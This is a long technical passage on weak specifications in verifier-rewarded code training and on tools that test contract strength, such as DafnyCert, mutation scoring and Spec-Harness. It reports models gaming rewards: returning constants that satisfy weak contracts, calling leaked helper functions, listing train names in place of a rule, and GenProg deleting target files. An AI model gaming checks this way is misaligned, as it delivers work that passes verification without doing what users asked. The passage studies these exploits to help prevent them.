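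In the earlier comparison on DafnyBench code generation, the largest model reached 93.5% with partial credit and 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward. Both rewards gave zero to programs that failed the audit, so the comparison supports partial credit but not the audit. Ma and colleagues report no run without the audit, so its contribution to the final rate is unknown. Partial credit made little difference when the model only had to write the annotations for correct code (76.7% against 75.2%).

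### A contract that was weak from the start

The audit can't detect whether the contract supplied by the task is already weak or leaks the answer. A program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing would score 3, the maximum, even though Ma and colleagues write that, with a frozen contract, "verifying always means solving the given problem". Counting obligations in advance doesn't help, because the count comes from the same weak contract.

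Annotation repair has some protection because the code is fixed, so the model can't substitute a constant. The environment also takes invariants and assertions from a reference proof, hides them from the model, and tests whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove them. These hidden tests can demand more than the contract does. But most DafnyBench repair tasks have none left after the researchers discard the tests that need no proof work, and code generation doesn't use them.

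As the paper describes it, the audit may also have a gap. Contracts often use helper predicates, but the paper's list of what the audit compares covers signatures, clauses and type declarations, not the bodies of predicates. According to one passage, code-generation tasks remove the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, and another passage adds functions. If a model could write the body of a predicate that the contract uses, it could weaken the contract without changing a clause. In the method that removes odd numbers, for example, it could define `IsEven` as `true` and return the whole array. In the log for that task, the audit protects the predicate's body, but the task was annotation repair, where all executable code is frozen.

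### Verified models and repository patches

Contracts in the other training set, *SWE-Proof*, have a median of eight postconditions, against two in DafnyBench. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a reported problem in a real Python project. The contract describes the required behaviour, and the model writes a small program to satisfy it, in a form that the Python verifier Nagini can check. Ma and colleagues report that success on held-out tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. The held-out set has 109 tasks, and no whole number of them gives 56.3%, so these figures probably come from a smaller sample.

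In a further experiment, the model also had to repair the project itself. Each submission contained a program to be verified and a patch, which was graded by the project's own tests. The model never saw these tests. The best rates, reached at different points in training, were 88.1% for full verification and 72.5% for passing patches. At the step with the best patch rate, 95 of 109 programs verified (87.2%) and 79 patches passed, so between 16 and 30 episodes ended with a verified program and a failed patch.

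Weak contracts may not explain all of those episodes, because the verifier never examines the patch. *SWE-Proof* claims that verification implies a working repair only if the patch is equivalent to the verified program. A model can prove the small program correct and then make a mistake in the repository. The contract also relies on assumptions about existing functions that the program calls, which researchers tested but did not prove. A weak contract is another possible cause, though *SWE-Proof* excludes some of the weakest contracts by requiring each one to reject the original faulty code.

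Working patches rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but the hidden tests also contributed to the reward during training, and their bonus for a complete repair was larger than the bonus for full verification. The rise therefore isn't evidence for the effect of verifier rewards alone either.

*SWE-Proof* gives more direct evidence of how much a good contract helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a contract and 95.1% with a correct one. When it had to write its own contract and verify against that, it did no better than with no contract.

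Only 56% of the contracts the model wrote passed an adversarial review. The paper also reports that 51% of contracts failed where the model resolved the issue and 92% where it didn't. The first figure implies an overall failure rate of 44%, which can't be lower than both of these, so the figures must refer to different samples or standards. Faulty contracts usually restricted only part of the required behaviour, although nothing in this evaluation trained the model to prefer contracts that are easy to satisfy.

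## How to test whether a specification is strong enough

A trainer who supplies the contracts can test them before training begins. The most conclusive tests come from DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues use to produce certificates for Dafny contracts. A certificate of strength proves that a contract allows exactly one output for each valid input. A certificate of weakness contains two verified programs and an input on which they return different results. Dafny can recheck either kind, so nobody has to trust DafnyCert.

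### Proving that only one output is possible

To prove strength, DafnyCert writes an extra method, called a harness, that calls the original method twice on equal inputs. Dafny then has to prove that the two results are equal. A simplified harness for a method that returns the larger of two integers looks like this:

```dafny
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
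  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}

method Larger_check(a1: int, b1: int, a2: int, b2: int)
  returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires a1 == a2 && b1 == b2
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Larger(a1, b1);
  m2 := Larger(a2, b2);
}
```

Dafny verifies a method call using only the called method's contract, not its body. In the harness, it can therefore assume only that `m1` and `m2` each satisfy the postconditions of `Larger` for the same inputs, and the two values could have come from different programs. If Dafny could use the body, the harness would not test the specification, because any deterministic program returns equal results for equal inputs.

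The proof succeeds here because each result is one of the two inputs, and neither is smaller than either input. If `m1` is `a` and `m2` is `b`, then `a >= b` and `b >= a`, so the two results are equal. Without the second postcondition, 7 and 8 would both be acceptable results for inputs 3 and 7, so the harness would fail.

In general, Dafny has to prove that

$$\forall x \in X_P,\ \forall y_1, y_2:\quad Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; y_1 = y_2.$$

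This establishes that there is at most one output. The original method verifies against the same contract, so there is also at least one. A vacuous contract could still pass, so DafnyCert adds `assert false` to the end of the harness and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. Dafny may miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues assume that the preconditions of contracts certified as strong can be satisfied. Running the precondition on one real input would settle whether it can be.

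A harness can also fail when the contract is strong. In one example, a method adds each element of a sequence to its neighbour, and the contract specifies both the length of the result and every element. Dafny didn't automatically prove that two sequences with equal elements are equal, so the proof failed until somebody added assertions stating this.

### Finding a second program

If the harness fails, DafnyCert searches for evidence of weakness:

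1. It compiles the original program to Python, generates up to 200 valid inputs and records the outputs.
2. It makes mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of the program, and keeps those that Dafny verifies against the unchanged contract.
3. It runs the surviving mutants on the recorded inputs until one returns a different output from the original.

The last step is necessary because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `a >= b` to `a > b` in the body of `Larger` doesn't change its output, because the two branches return the same number when the inputs are equal.

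This search found the constant program for the ladder problem, `AddMinimumRungs`. The mutant replaces the whole body with `result := 0`. It differs from the original on the input with a single rung at height 463, for which the original returns 462.

Random guesses would rarely produce a valid ladder, because the precondition requires the heights to be positive and strictly increasing. DafnyCert detects common preconditions and builds inputs that satisfy them. Without this step, it would have found no valid input for 346 methods in the dataset.

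Before accepting a certificate, a validator checks that the original method and contract are unchanged and that the added code contains no unproved assumptions, then runs Dafny again. These checks remove the need to trust the person or language model that wrote the certificate.

### Certificates for 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues certified every method in a dataset drawn from two benchmarks.

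| | Methods | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

DafnyCert produced 3,570 of the certificates (91.3%) automatically, in 58 hours of computing time. Silva and colleagues completed four more by hand, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336 for about $90. The strong contracts that DafnyCert missed usually needed a proof by induction. For most of the weak ones it missed, it had found either no valid input or no input on which a surviving mutant differed from the original.

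In the table, 85% of contracts appear weak, but the sample is too skewed to estimate how common weak contracts are. Most of the methods come from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), for which a language model wrote two contracts per problem: a detailed one based on the description and a weaker one that verifies. The code paired with the detailed contracts usually fails to verify, and Silva and colleagues left out 2,612 methods for that reason. The dataset therefore includes the deliberately weaker contracts and probably lacks most of the detailed ones. In Dafny-Synthesis, which has no such pairs, 23% of the contracts are weak.

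The certificates are more informative about the benchmarks' own labels. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so the fairest comparison uses files with a single method. In these files, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) are weak. This figure also covers only methods that verify. Weak contracts are easier to verify, so the share of weak contracts among all those labelled strong may be lower.

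Of the 1,175 contracts labelled weak, 88 are actually strong. Two of the researchers read ten of these 88, and all ten matched their task descriptions. In five of the ten cases, the version labelled strong had no postcondition. The label records only which step of the process produced a contract, and nobody had assessed the contract itself.

Human labels were much better, but by the published counts, about 10% of the Dafny-Synthesis contracts that people had labelled strong (19 of 185) are weak.

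In a sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, one kind of mutant, which replaces the method body with default values such as 0, exposed about 69% of the weak contracts but made up only 0.6% of all the mutants tried. A trainer can therefore catch many of the most exploitable contracts with very little computation.

### VeriEquivBench's equivalence check

DafnyCert's harness builds on an earlier check by Zeng and colleagues, which also needs a verified implementation. It assumes that an arbitrary output satisfies the contract, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the method returns that same output. If the proof succeeds, the contract is strong.

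Zeng and colleagues applied the check to three older benchmarks. It succeeded on 76.22% of the examples in Dafny-Synthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. The check also fails when a contract is strong but Dafny cannot find the proof, so the remaining contracts are not all weak. On the certified dataset, the check identified 453 of the 587 strong contracts, while DafnyCert identified 515.

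Arrays cause some of the false alarms. Dafny has fewer facts to work with when an array is made up for the check than when a real call returns it. For example, it cannot assume that the made-up array existed before the next call. The proof can therefore fail even if the contract determines every element. DafnyCert avoids this by making two real calls.

One contract that Zeng and colleagues present as weak appears to be a false alarm of this kind. The method swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the contract specifies the new value at every position. They call it ambiguous because it does not require the array's length to stay the same, but the length of a Dafny array cannot change. Adding that requirement as a postcondition helps the check succeed without excluding any program.

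### Mutation scores

Mutants can also provide a score instead of a certificate. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) introduce FormalBench, in which language models write contracts for 700 Java programs. The researchers alter each program in many small ways and score the contract by the share of these mutants that fail to verify against it. A high score suggests that the contract constrains the program closely.

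The method needs only a program, a contract and a verifier, but the score can't prove whether an individual contract is complete. To compare the score with human judgement, annotators classified 20 contracts, judging eight complete and twelve incomplete. The complete contracts scored 0.91 on average and the incomplete ones 0.77. Even so, a contract can reject three-quarters of its mutants and still have a serious gap.

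A mutation score can be too low or too high. A mutant that behaves like the original survives however strong the contract is, which lowers the score. A mutant may also fail verification only because the loop invariants no longer fit its code, which raises the score even if the contract allows the new behaviour. Silva and colleagues saw both kinds of error among 324 methods that DafnyCert could score but not certify. Of the 72 strong contracts in this group, 61 scored below 100%, while 21 weak contracts reached 100%. These were the hardest cases, so the scores of strong and weak contracts may overlap less elsewhere.

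### Using a test suite to interpret mutants

A surviving mutant shows that a contract leaves some behavior unspecified, though its author may have intended that. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu use the project's existing tests to help decide whether the gap is intentional. Their tool, Fast, verifies each mutant and also runs it through the test suite.

| Mutant verifies? | Mutant passes the tests? | Likely meaning |
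|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The contract lacks a condition that the tests contain |
| Yes | Yes, and the tests cover the change | The contract leaves this open on purpose |
| Yes | Yes, but the tests do not cover the change | Unclear, so a person has to decide |
| No | Yes | The tests may be incomplete, or the proof hints may no longer fit |
| No | No | Usually expected, though outdated proof hints can hide a gap |

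One case study was the Diem Payment Network, a formally verified program for digital payments. Fast found 404 places where it could alter the code, and 16 of the resulting mutants verified. Eight of these failed the tests, and all eight exposed real omissions in the specification. Manual review of the eight that passed found five more omissions. The other three mutants were harmless. One behaved identically to the original, and two changed values that the developers had deliberately left unspecified.

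The first omission was a postcondition requiring a counter to go up by one after each payment transaction. Fast changed the increment to zero, and the program still verified. If the counter had not increased, an attacker could have submitted an old transaction again. A unit test caught the mutant, and the developers added the postcondition.

Ji and Xu also found 21 gaps in the specification of S2N, Amazon's implementation of the TLS security protocol. The method depends on tests written independently of the contract, because a mutant passes both if the tests and the contract reflect the same misunderstanding.

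### Testing the contract on inputs and outputs

A more direct test checks whether the contract accepts a specific input and output. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) does this for Java with Spec-Harness. Spec-Harness needs inputs with known correct outputs, and it changes those outputs slightly to make wrong ones, for example by adding to or subtracting from an integer. One score is the share of correct pairs that the postcondition accepts, and another is the share of altered pairs that it rejects. `ensures true` accepts every pair, so it scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Two other scores test the precondition on valid and invalid inputs.

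Misu and colleagues show that a high verification rate can be a poor measure of specification quality. Houdini, an older tool, fills templates with a program's variables and deletes every condition that the verifier cannot prove. On one benchmark, its contracts verified for 86.7% of the methods, but only 2% of the methods had a contract that scored at least 0.5 on both postcondition measures.

Even that threshold is lenient. Suppose the contract for `Larger` requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. It rejects altered outputs that are too small but accepts those that are too large. If half the altered outputs are too small and half too large, the contract scores 1 and 0.5 and counts as meaningful, although it allows infinitely many wrong answers.

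Altered outputs share two other drawbacks with SpecRL's negative tests. They may not resemble the mistakes that programs make, and when a task has several right answers, an altered output may be one of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using data from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. After a program has passed the official tests, other competitors may submit inputs, called hacks, that they expect to break it. If a hack works, the program's output is a realistic wrong answer. The site's own checker determines which outputs are correct, so a task can have several right answers.

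The benchmark contains 581 tasks in which a model writes a Verus contract from a problem description. The tests check whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Verus normally can't run a contract, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature that translates contracts into executable code. The model sees three sample tests, all with data the contract should accept, and the rest stay hidden.

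Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models, wrote contracts that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote contracts that accepted every example they should on 76.6% of the tasks, but the share fell to 57.8% when the contracts also had to reject every example they should. A trainer who tested contracts only against correct examples would have missed many weak ones.

A model that can solve a programming task can still write a faulty contract for it. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote faulty contracts for 187 tasks that had a unique right answer and available Python results, and it solved 153 of those tasks in Python.

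Passing all these tests is strong evidence, but not proof, that a contract rejects every wrong answer. The typical task has 29 tests with wrong outputs, so a contract can still accept a wrong answer that no competitor's program produced. The method also needs many tests, which most newly written training tasks lack.

### Ratings by language models

A language model can compare a contract with its English description without tests or a reference program. Tan relied on such ratings to filter training tasks. This method scales easily, but a favourable rating doesn't prove that the contract is correct. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own contracts that their tests had shown to be faulty, and it approved 49 of them (25.7%).

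Zeng and colleagues use a less direct comparison. One model translates the contract back into English, based on the simplest program that would satisfy it, and a second model compares the translation with the original description. In one trial, they removed the conditions requiring neighbouring rooms on a museum route to be connected. The translation described a program that never checks connections, and the second model scored the pair 30 out of 100.

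Other examples give less reason to trust the judge. The judgements printed for two tasks, one about a museum and one about a chess tournament, discuss mountain elevations and ski-resort revenues. The low scores may have been correct, but the explanations do not show that the judge compared the right texts.

### Strong contracts for the wrong task

The chess example also shows what a uniqueness check misses. The task is to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament bracket. The model's contract instead requires

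```dafny
ensures count == exponential(2, |players| - 1)
```

where `exponential` is an ordinary function in the same file. This contract allows exactly one output, so it passes the equivalence check, and that output is wrong. For three players it requires 4. There are actually six ways to place three players in the bracket, or three if swapping the opponents in the first match makes no difference.

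A check that uses only the program and the contract cannot detect this fault, because what people wanted is stated in the task description. The contract also leaks its answer, because a method could call `exponential` directly. Uniqueness checks do not penalise leaks, and contracts that state the answer as a function are especially easy for them to certify. For Farm-area, both calls in the harness return `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and Dafny can prove them equal without using the formula.

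A uniqueness check can also flag a good contract, such as one for a search that may return any position where the key occurs. DafnyCert would correctly certify this contract as weak, but a trainer who discarded every weak contract would lose a sound task.

A model that writes both the program and the contract can exploit uniqueness checks. For example, the program `result := 0` with the postcondition `result == 0` passes them all. Zeng and colleagues saw milder versions of this. On their new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching programs and contracts, 2.65%, but many of these programs were simplified and didn't do what the user had asked.

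Finding these faults requires information from outside the contract. A reference solution supplies outputs that the contract should accept, and if it passes verification, full reward is attainable. But the solution and the contract can reflect the same misunderstanding, and when a task has several right answers, the solution gives only one.

Withheld tests check the programs that a model submits, and the model cannot tailor its programs to them. They catch a wrong constant that a weak contract accepts, but not the use of a leaked helper that returns the right answer. Their independence also matters. The faulty tournament program passed at least 85% of the tests that the same language model had generated with the problem.

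A human reader can notice that a contract reveals the algorithm or that the description has more than one reasonable interpretation. But careful readers have missed serious gaps in specifications that experts wrote.

### Specification bugs in expert-written systems

The problem predates code-writing language models. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. One of them, IronFleet, still passed verification with its duplicate check disabled. Without that check, a system that keeps a counter could add 2 after a single request to add 1.

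Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none was in the verified protocols.

Much of that study depended on people reading code. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues combined three techniques into a more systematic method. One is an automatic check that flags outputs the contract leaves unconstrained or constrains only partly. Another is for developers to write small proofs about specific cases, such as a proof that a sorting contract rejects the empty list as the result for `[1, 6, 7, 2]`. If the contract requires only that the output is in order, the proof fails and the developer learns that a condition is missing.

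The remaining technique mutates the specification instead of the program. Suppose a method returns `a + 1` and its contract requires `result >= a`. Changing `>=` to `>` makes the contract stricter, and the same program still verifies. The original contract therefore allows returning `a`, which the program never does, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. Goldweber and colleagues prefer this approach because a tool can automatically discard changes that only weaken a contract, which is generally impossible for changes to a program.

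Tools for testing specifications found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, including a SAT solver and an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. These tools show where a specification may differ from the developer's intention, but they cannot prove that the specification is right.

### Checking a proposed training task

No single check catches every fault, so a contract should go through several, starting with those that take the least effort and moving to the more demanding ones only if it passes. Suppose someone proposes the ladder problem for training, with its original contract and a known example in which rungs at heights 1, 3, 5 and 10 with a maximum step of 2 require two extra rungs.

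1. *Run the precondition on real inputs.* It should accept the example and reject a maximum step of 0. This catches vacuous preconditions and ones that exclude valid inputs. It has to come early because the proofs below consider only inputs that the precondition allows.

2. *Submit trivial programs.* Try an empty body, default values, the unchanged input where the types allow it, and a direct call to each function that the contract uses. The ladder contract fails immediately, since `result := 0` verifies. Suppose the author then requires the result to equal `Needed(rungs, dist)`, a new helper that computes the answer. The constant no longer verifies, but a call to `Needed` does. This step therefore catches both trivial postconditions and callable leaks.

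3. *Look for formulas that a model could copy.* Declaring `Needed` as ghost code prevents the call but leaves its definition in view. The author could instead require that some set of `result` extra rungs makes every step short enough and that no smaller set does. This describes the right answer without giving a method for finding it.

4. *Try to prove that the output is unique.* The new contract should pass, because two different numbers cannot both be the smallest. A proof rules out every remaining underconstrained output, provided that the one allowed output is right. If the proof fails, search for two verified programs that disagree and compare both outputs with the task. One may be wrong, or the task may have several right answers.

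5. *Test the contract on correct and wrong outputs.* Suppose the author forgot that the climber starts on the floor and counted only the gaps between rungs. The contract would still be strong, but for a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 it would require 0 instead of 462. A known correct pair exposes this fault, which a uniqueness proof cannot find. Wrong outputs are especially useful if the uniqueness proof failed.

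6. *Verify a reference solution.* This catches infeasible contracts. It may take considerable work, because the reference needs loop invariants and perhaps lemmas, so it makes sense to settle the contract first.

7. *Have a person compare the contract with the description.* The reader should look for ambiguity and for assumptions that the contract, the reference and the tests all share. Automated comparisons between the three will miss a mistake that they have in common.

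8. *Inspect accepted programs during training.* Withheld tests catch wrong programs that got through the earlier checks. Someone should also read a sample, including the shortest programs, since a one-line call to a helper can pass every test. The sample should come from many different tasks, because a shortcut that works on only a few contracts is easy to miss in a handful of logs.

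## How this relates to specification gaming in general

Researchers knew about specification gaming long before anyone trained language models on a verifier's verdict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and breed new ones from the highest scorers. These algorithms often produced unexpected but "formally correct" solutions. One was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but it evolved a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper also discusses Goodhart's law, under which an objective that correlates well with the task at first can stop doing so once an algorithm optimises it strongly.

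*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) draws on a collection of about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. The remedy is to add the missing conditions, such as requiring the block's top face to be above its bottom face, much as one would fix a weak contract by adding a postcondition.

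The everyday example of a student who copies another student's homework is closer to a leaked answer. The copied answers are right, so marking them more carefully won't reveal whether the student learned anything. The same is true of a program that calls the helper in Farm-area.

### Cases from program repair

The nearest precedent in code comes from GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs by varying their code and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no elements out of order.

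This is effectively a trivial postcondition, like a sorting contract that requires only that the output be in order. A proof would not have helped, because an empty list satisfies the condition for every input.

In another GenProg case, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target output stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors. This is tampering, like rewriting a postcondition as `ensures true`, and a trainer can prevent it by protecting the files. When researchers instead limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Dafny would reject these because it normally requires a proof that a program finishes.

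None of the GenProg cases involves an exposed answer. The closest example in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from an experiment on learning. Simulated creatures had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, but the researchers always presented food and poison alternately. Evolution produced neural networks that ignored the objects and chose the opposite of whatever had been correct last time. Their choices were correct, so a stricter score would have changed nothing. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order, much as one would fix a leaky contract by rewriting it.

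### When two rewards rank policies in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when optimising one reward could make another worse. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing outputs, such as a language model's probabilities for each possible program. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards it earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

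$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

For Cowbell Packing, let the first function be the verifier reward and the second be 1 for a verified program that does the task and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Verifier reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attempts the task and succeeds 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attempts the task and always succeeds | 1 | 1 |

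The constant scores higher than the 40% policy under the verifier reward but lower under the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Under the verifier reward, the constant only ties with the policy that always succeeds. It therefore has an advantage exactly when honest attempts sometimes fail, and the advantage is largest on tasks with difficult proofs.

The reversal doesn't depend on randomness. Suppose the contracts for two tasks accept 0 as an answer. A model that solves the first task and fails the second averages 0.5 on both the verifier reward and the true reward, while a model that returns 0 for both tasks averages 1 on the verifier reward and 0 on the true reward.

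Skalse and colleagues prove that if we consider all randomised policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or they rank every pair of policies identically. For pass-or-fail rewards on a single task, this means the verifier must accept exactly the correct programs. Accepting a wrong program produces the reversal in the table, but rejecting a correct one also produces a reversal. If the true reward depends only on what a program does when it runs, a policy that always writes a correct search without its loop invariants has a verifier reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while the 40% policy still has 0.4 on both. Dafny rejects many correct programs for lack of a proof, so by this definition a verifier reward can be hackable even with a perfect contract.

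Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" because it treats both kinds of reversal alike. Training is unlikely to find complex behaviour that earns little reward, so rejecting a correct program is usually less of a concern than accepting a wrong one. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

Farm-area fits the definition less well. If the true reward counts correct programs, a call to the helper earns 1 on both measures, so there is no reversal. The definition therefore does not cover the trainer's objection that the call shows no skill.

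Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which compares the result with a base policy. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy reward $\tilde{r}$ is hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}$ is an optimal policy for the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy. The proxy also has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy.

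If the base policy is the untrained model, this definition of reward hacking is very lenient for verified code. Tan's model started with a true reward near zero, so a few more genuine solutions would keep its true reward above its starting level even if it later used shortcuts on most tasks. Specification hacking can therefore supply most of a model's reward without meeting the definition.

### What a sound verifier removes

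A sound verifier accepts only programs that meet their contracts, which eliminates a large class of errors that unit tests allow. For example, the program repair tool GenProg often produced patches that passed the tests but broke requirements the tests did not cover. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), this problem is common among repair tools that use tests to measure correctness. If the contract states a requirement, a sound verifier checks it on every permitted input.

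*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) examines faults in the checker itself. The study fuzzes reward checkers by feeding them many deliberately awkward answers, and compares a faulty version of each with a stricter one. The faulty code checker ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted about 56% of the wrong programs. In a test that removed the faults one at a time, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker required a returned value, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

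Such faults are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a search over a fixed set of answer templates needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that a faulty mathematics checker rewarded, and it never needed more than four. These experiments were small and used deliberately planted bugs, so the rates do not estimate how often real checkers fail. But Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that the study's stricter rules counted as wrong.

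A sound program verifier would reject most of the bad code in this study if the contract describes the required result. Printed text does not satisfy a condition on a returned value, and a program that hard-codes the visible tests fails on other inputs. But the script around the verifier is ordinary software and can have bugs. A trainer could fuzz it by submitting altered contracts, forbidden constructs and emptied files, and checking that none earns a reward.

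Natural weaknesses in unit tests do not involve a malfunction in the checker. Zhang explains that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out as random noise would. The same is true of a weak contract. But a program that games a test suite must still give correct outputs for the tested inputs, while the constant for Cowbell Packing can be wrong even on the example in the task description.

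Zhang also found that these errors were predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This measure of leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded output during training. A similar audit could run withheld tests on verified programs, but it would reveal little with a model like Tan's, which at first produced almost no programs that verified.

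A sound verifier can also miss faults in the description of the system around a program. Silva and colleagues mention CompCert, a formally verified C compiler whose model of PowerPC processors did not limit the width of one instruction field, although the real hardware does. A proof based on that model could be valid even if the instruction did not fit the hardware.

### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

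*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic task in which the prompt contains the answers that the checker will look for. The model reads descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the submitted rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

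To detect this, Helff and colleagues check each answer again on a logically equivalent task, in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other attributes stay the same. A genuine rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each. The table shows some of the results.

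| Model | Hard tasks solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts on the 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

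The label check alone would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the hard tasks. Models took shortcuts mostly on difficult tasks, which suggests that they did so mainly when they could not find a rule. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found far more genuine solutions.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the models they classify as trained without RLVR, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

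Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy's reward came from the original label check and the other's from the check with new names. For the first copy, the scores on the two checks diverged around step 250 and the gap grew to about 3.5 points, while for the second it stayed near zero. The weak check therefore caused the shortcuts in this setting, although the experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

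Some models wrote their list as a rule, for example one that classifies a train as eastbound if it contains any of several named cars. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that optimisation favours concealing the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the task requires a rule, and this is the easiest way to write a list as one.

Like the leaked helper in Farm-area, the labels let the model copy information that the checker uses. But a list of trains is useless for a new train, while `RemainingFarmArea` returns the right value for any farm. Renaming would therefore be less useful in Dafny. If the trainer renamed the helper after the model submitted its program, the direct call would fail, but so would a legitimate proof whose loop invariants mention the helper. Blocking the old name only in executable code would do no more than declaring the function ghost.

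### Has the model misbehaved?

Krakovna and colleagues write that a researcher developing a learning algorithm can see specification gaming as a sign that the algorithm is capable, because an agent that finds a loophole has achieved the objective it received. The same behaviour is a failure for someone who wants the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks. They attribute this failure to the specification, not the algorithm.

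*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes reward hacking from deliberate deception. A model needs no hidden goal to exploit a loophole, because training rewards it for doing so. On this view, code that satisfies a weak contract by returning a constant is evidence about the reward, not about the model's intentions.

This argument is strongest when the prompt contains only a contract. If the contract is `ensures result >= 0`, returning 0 does everything the prompt requires, and calling it misbehaviour assumes that the model should have solved a task the prompt didn't state. The method's name may hint at that task, but the contract fits many tasks with a non-negative result.

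Tan's prompts included a task description, so the program that returned a constant for Cowbell Packing ignored part of the request. Someone who hired a programmer and received that program would have good reason to complain. But the reward never depended on the description, so training did not discourage the model from ignoring it. This fault in the reward explains the behaviour, but the program is still not an acceptable answer to the prompt.

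A leaked helper is harder to classify, because calling `RemainingFarmArea` satisfies both the contract and a request to compute the area. The model has ignored an instruction only if the prompt told it to write the algorithm itself. In the post introducing her list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that is clearly a hack. That label is hard to justify for a call that an ordinary programmer would also make.

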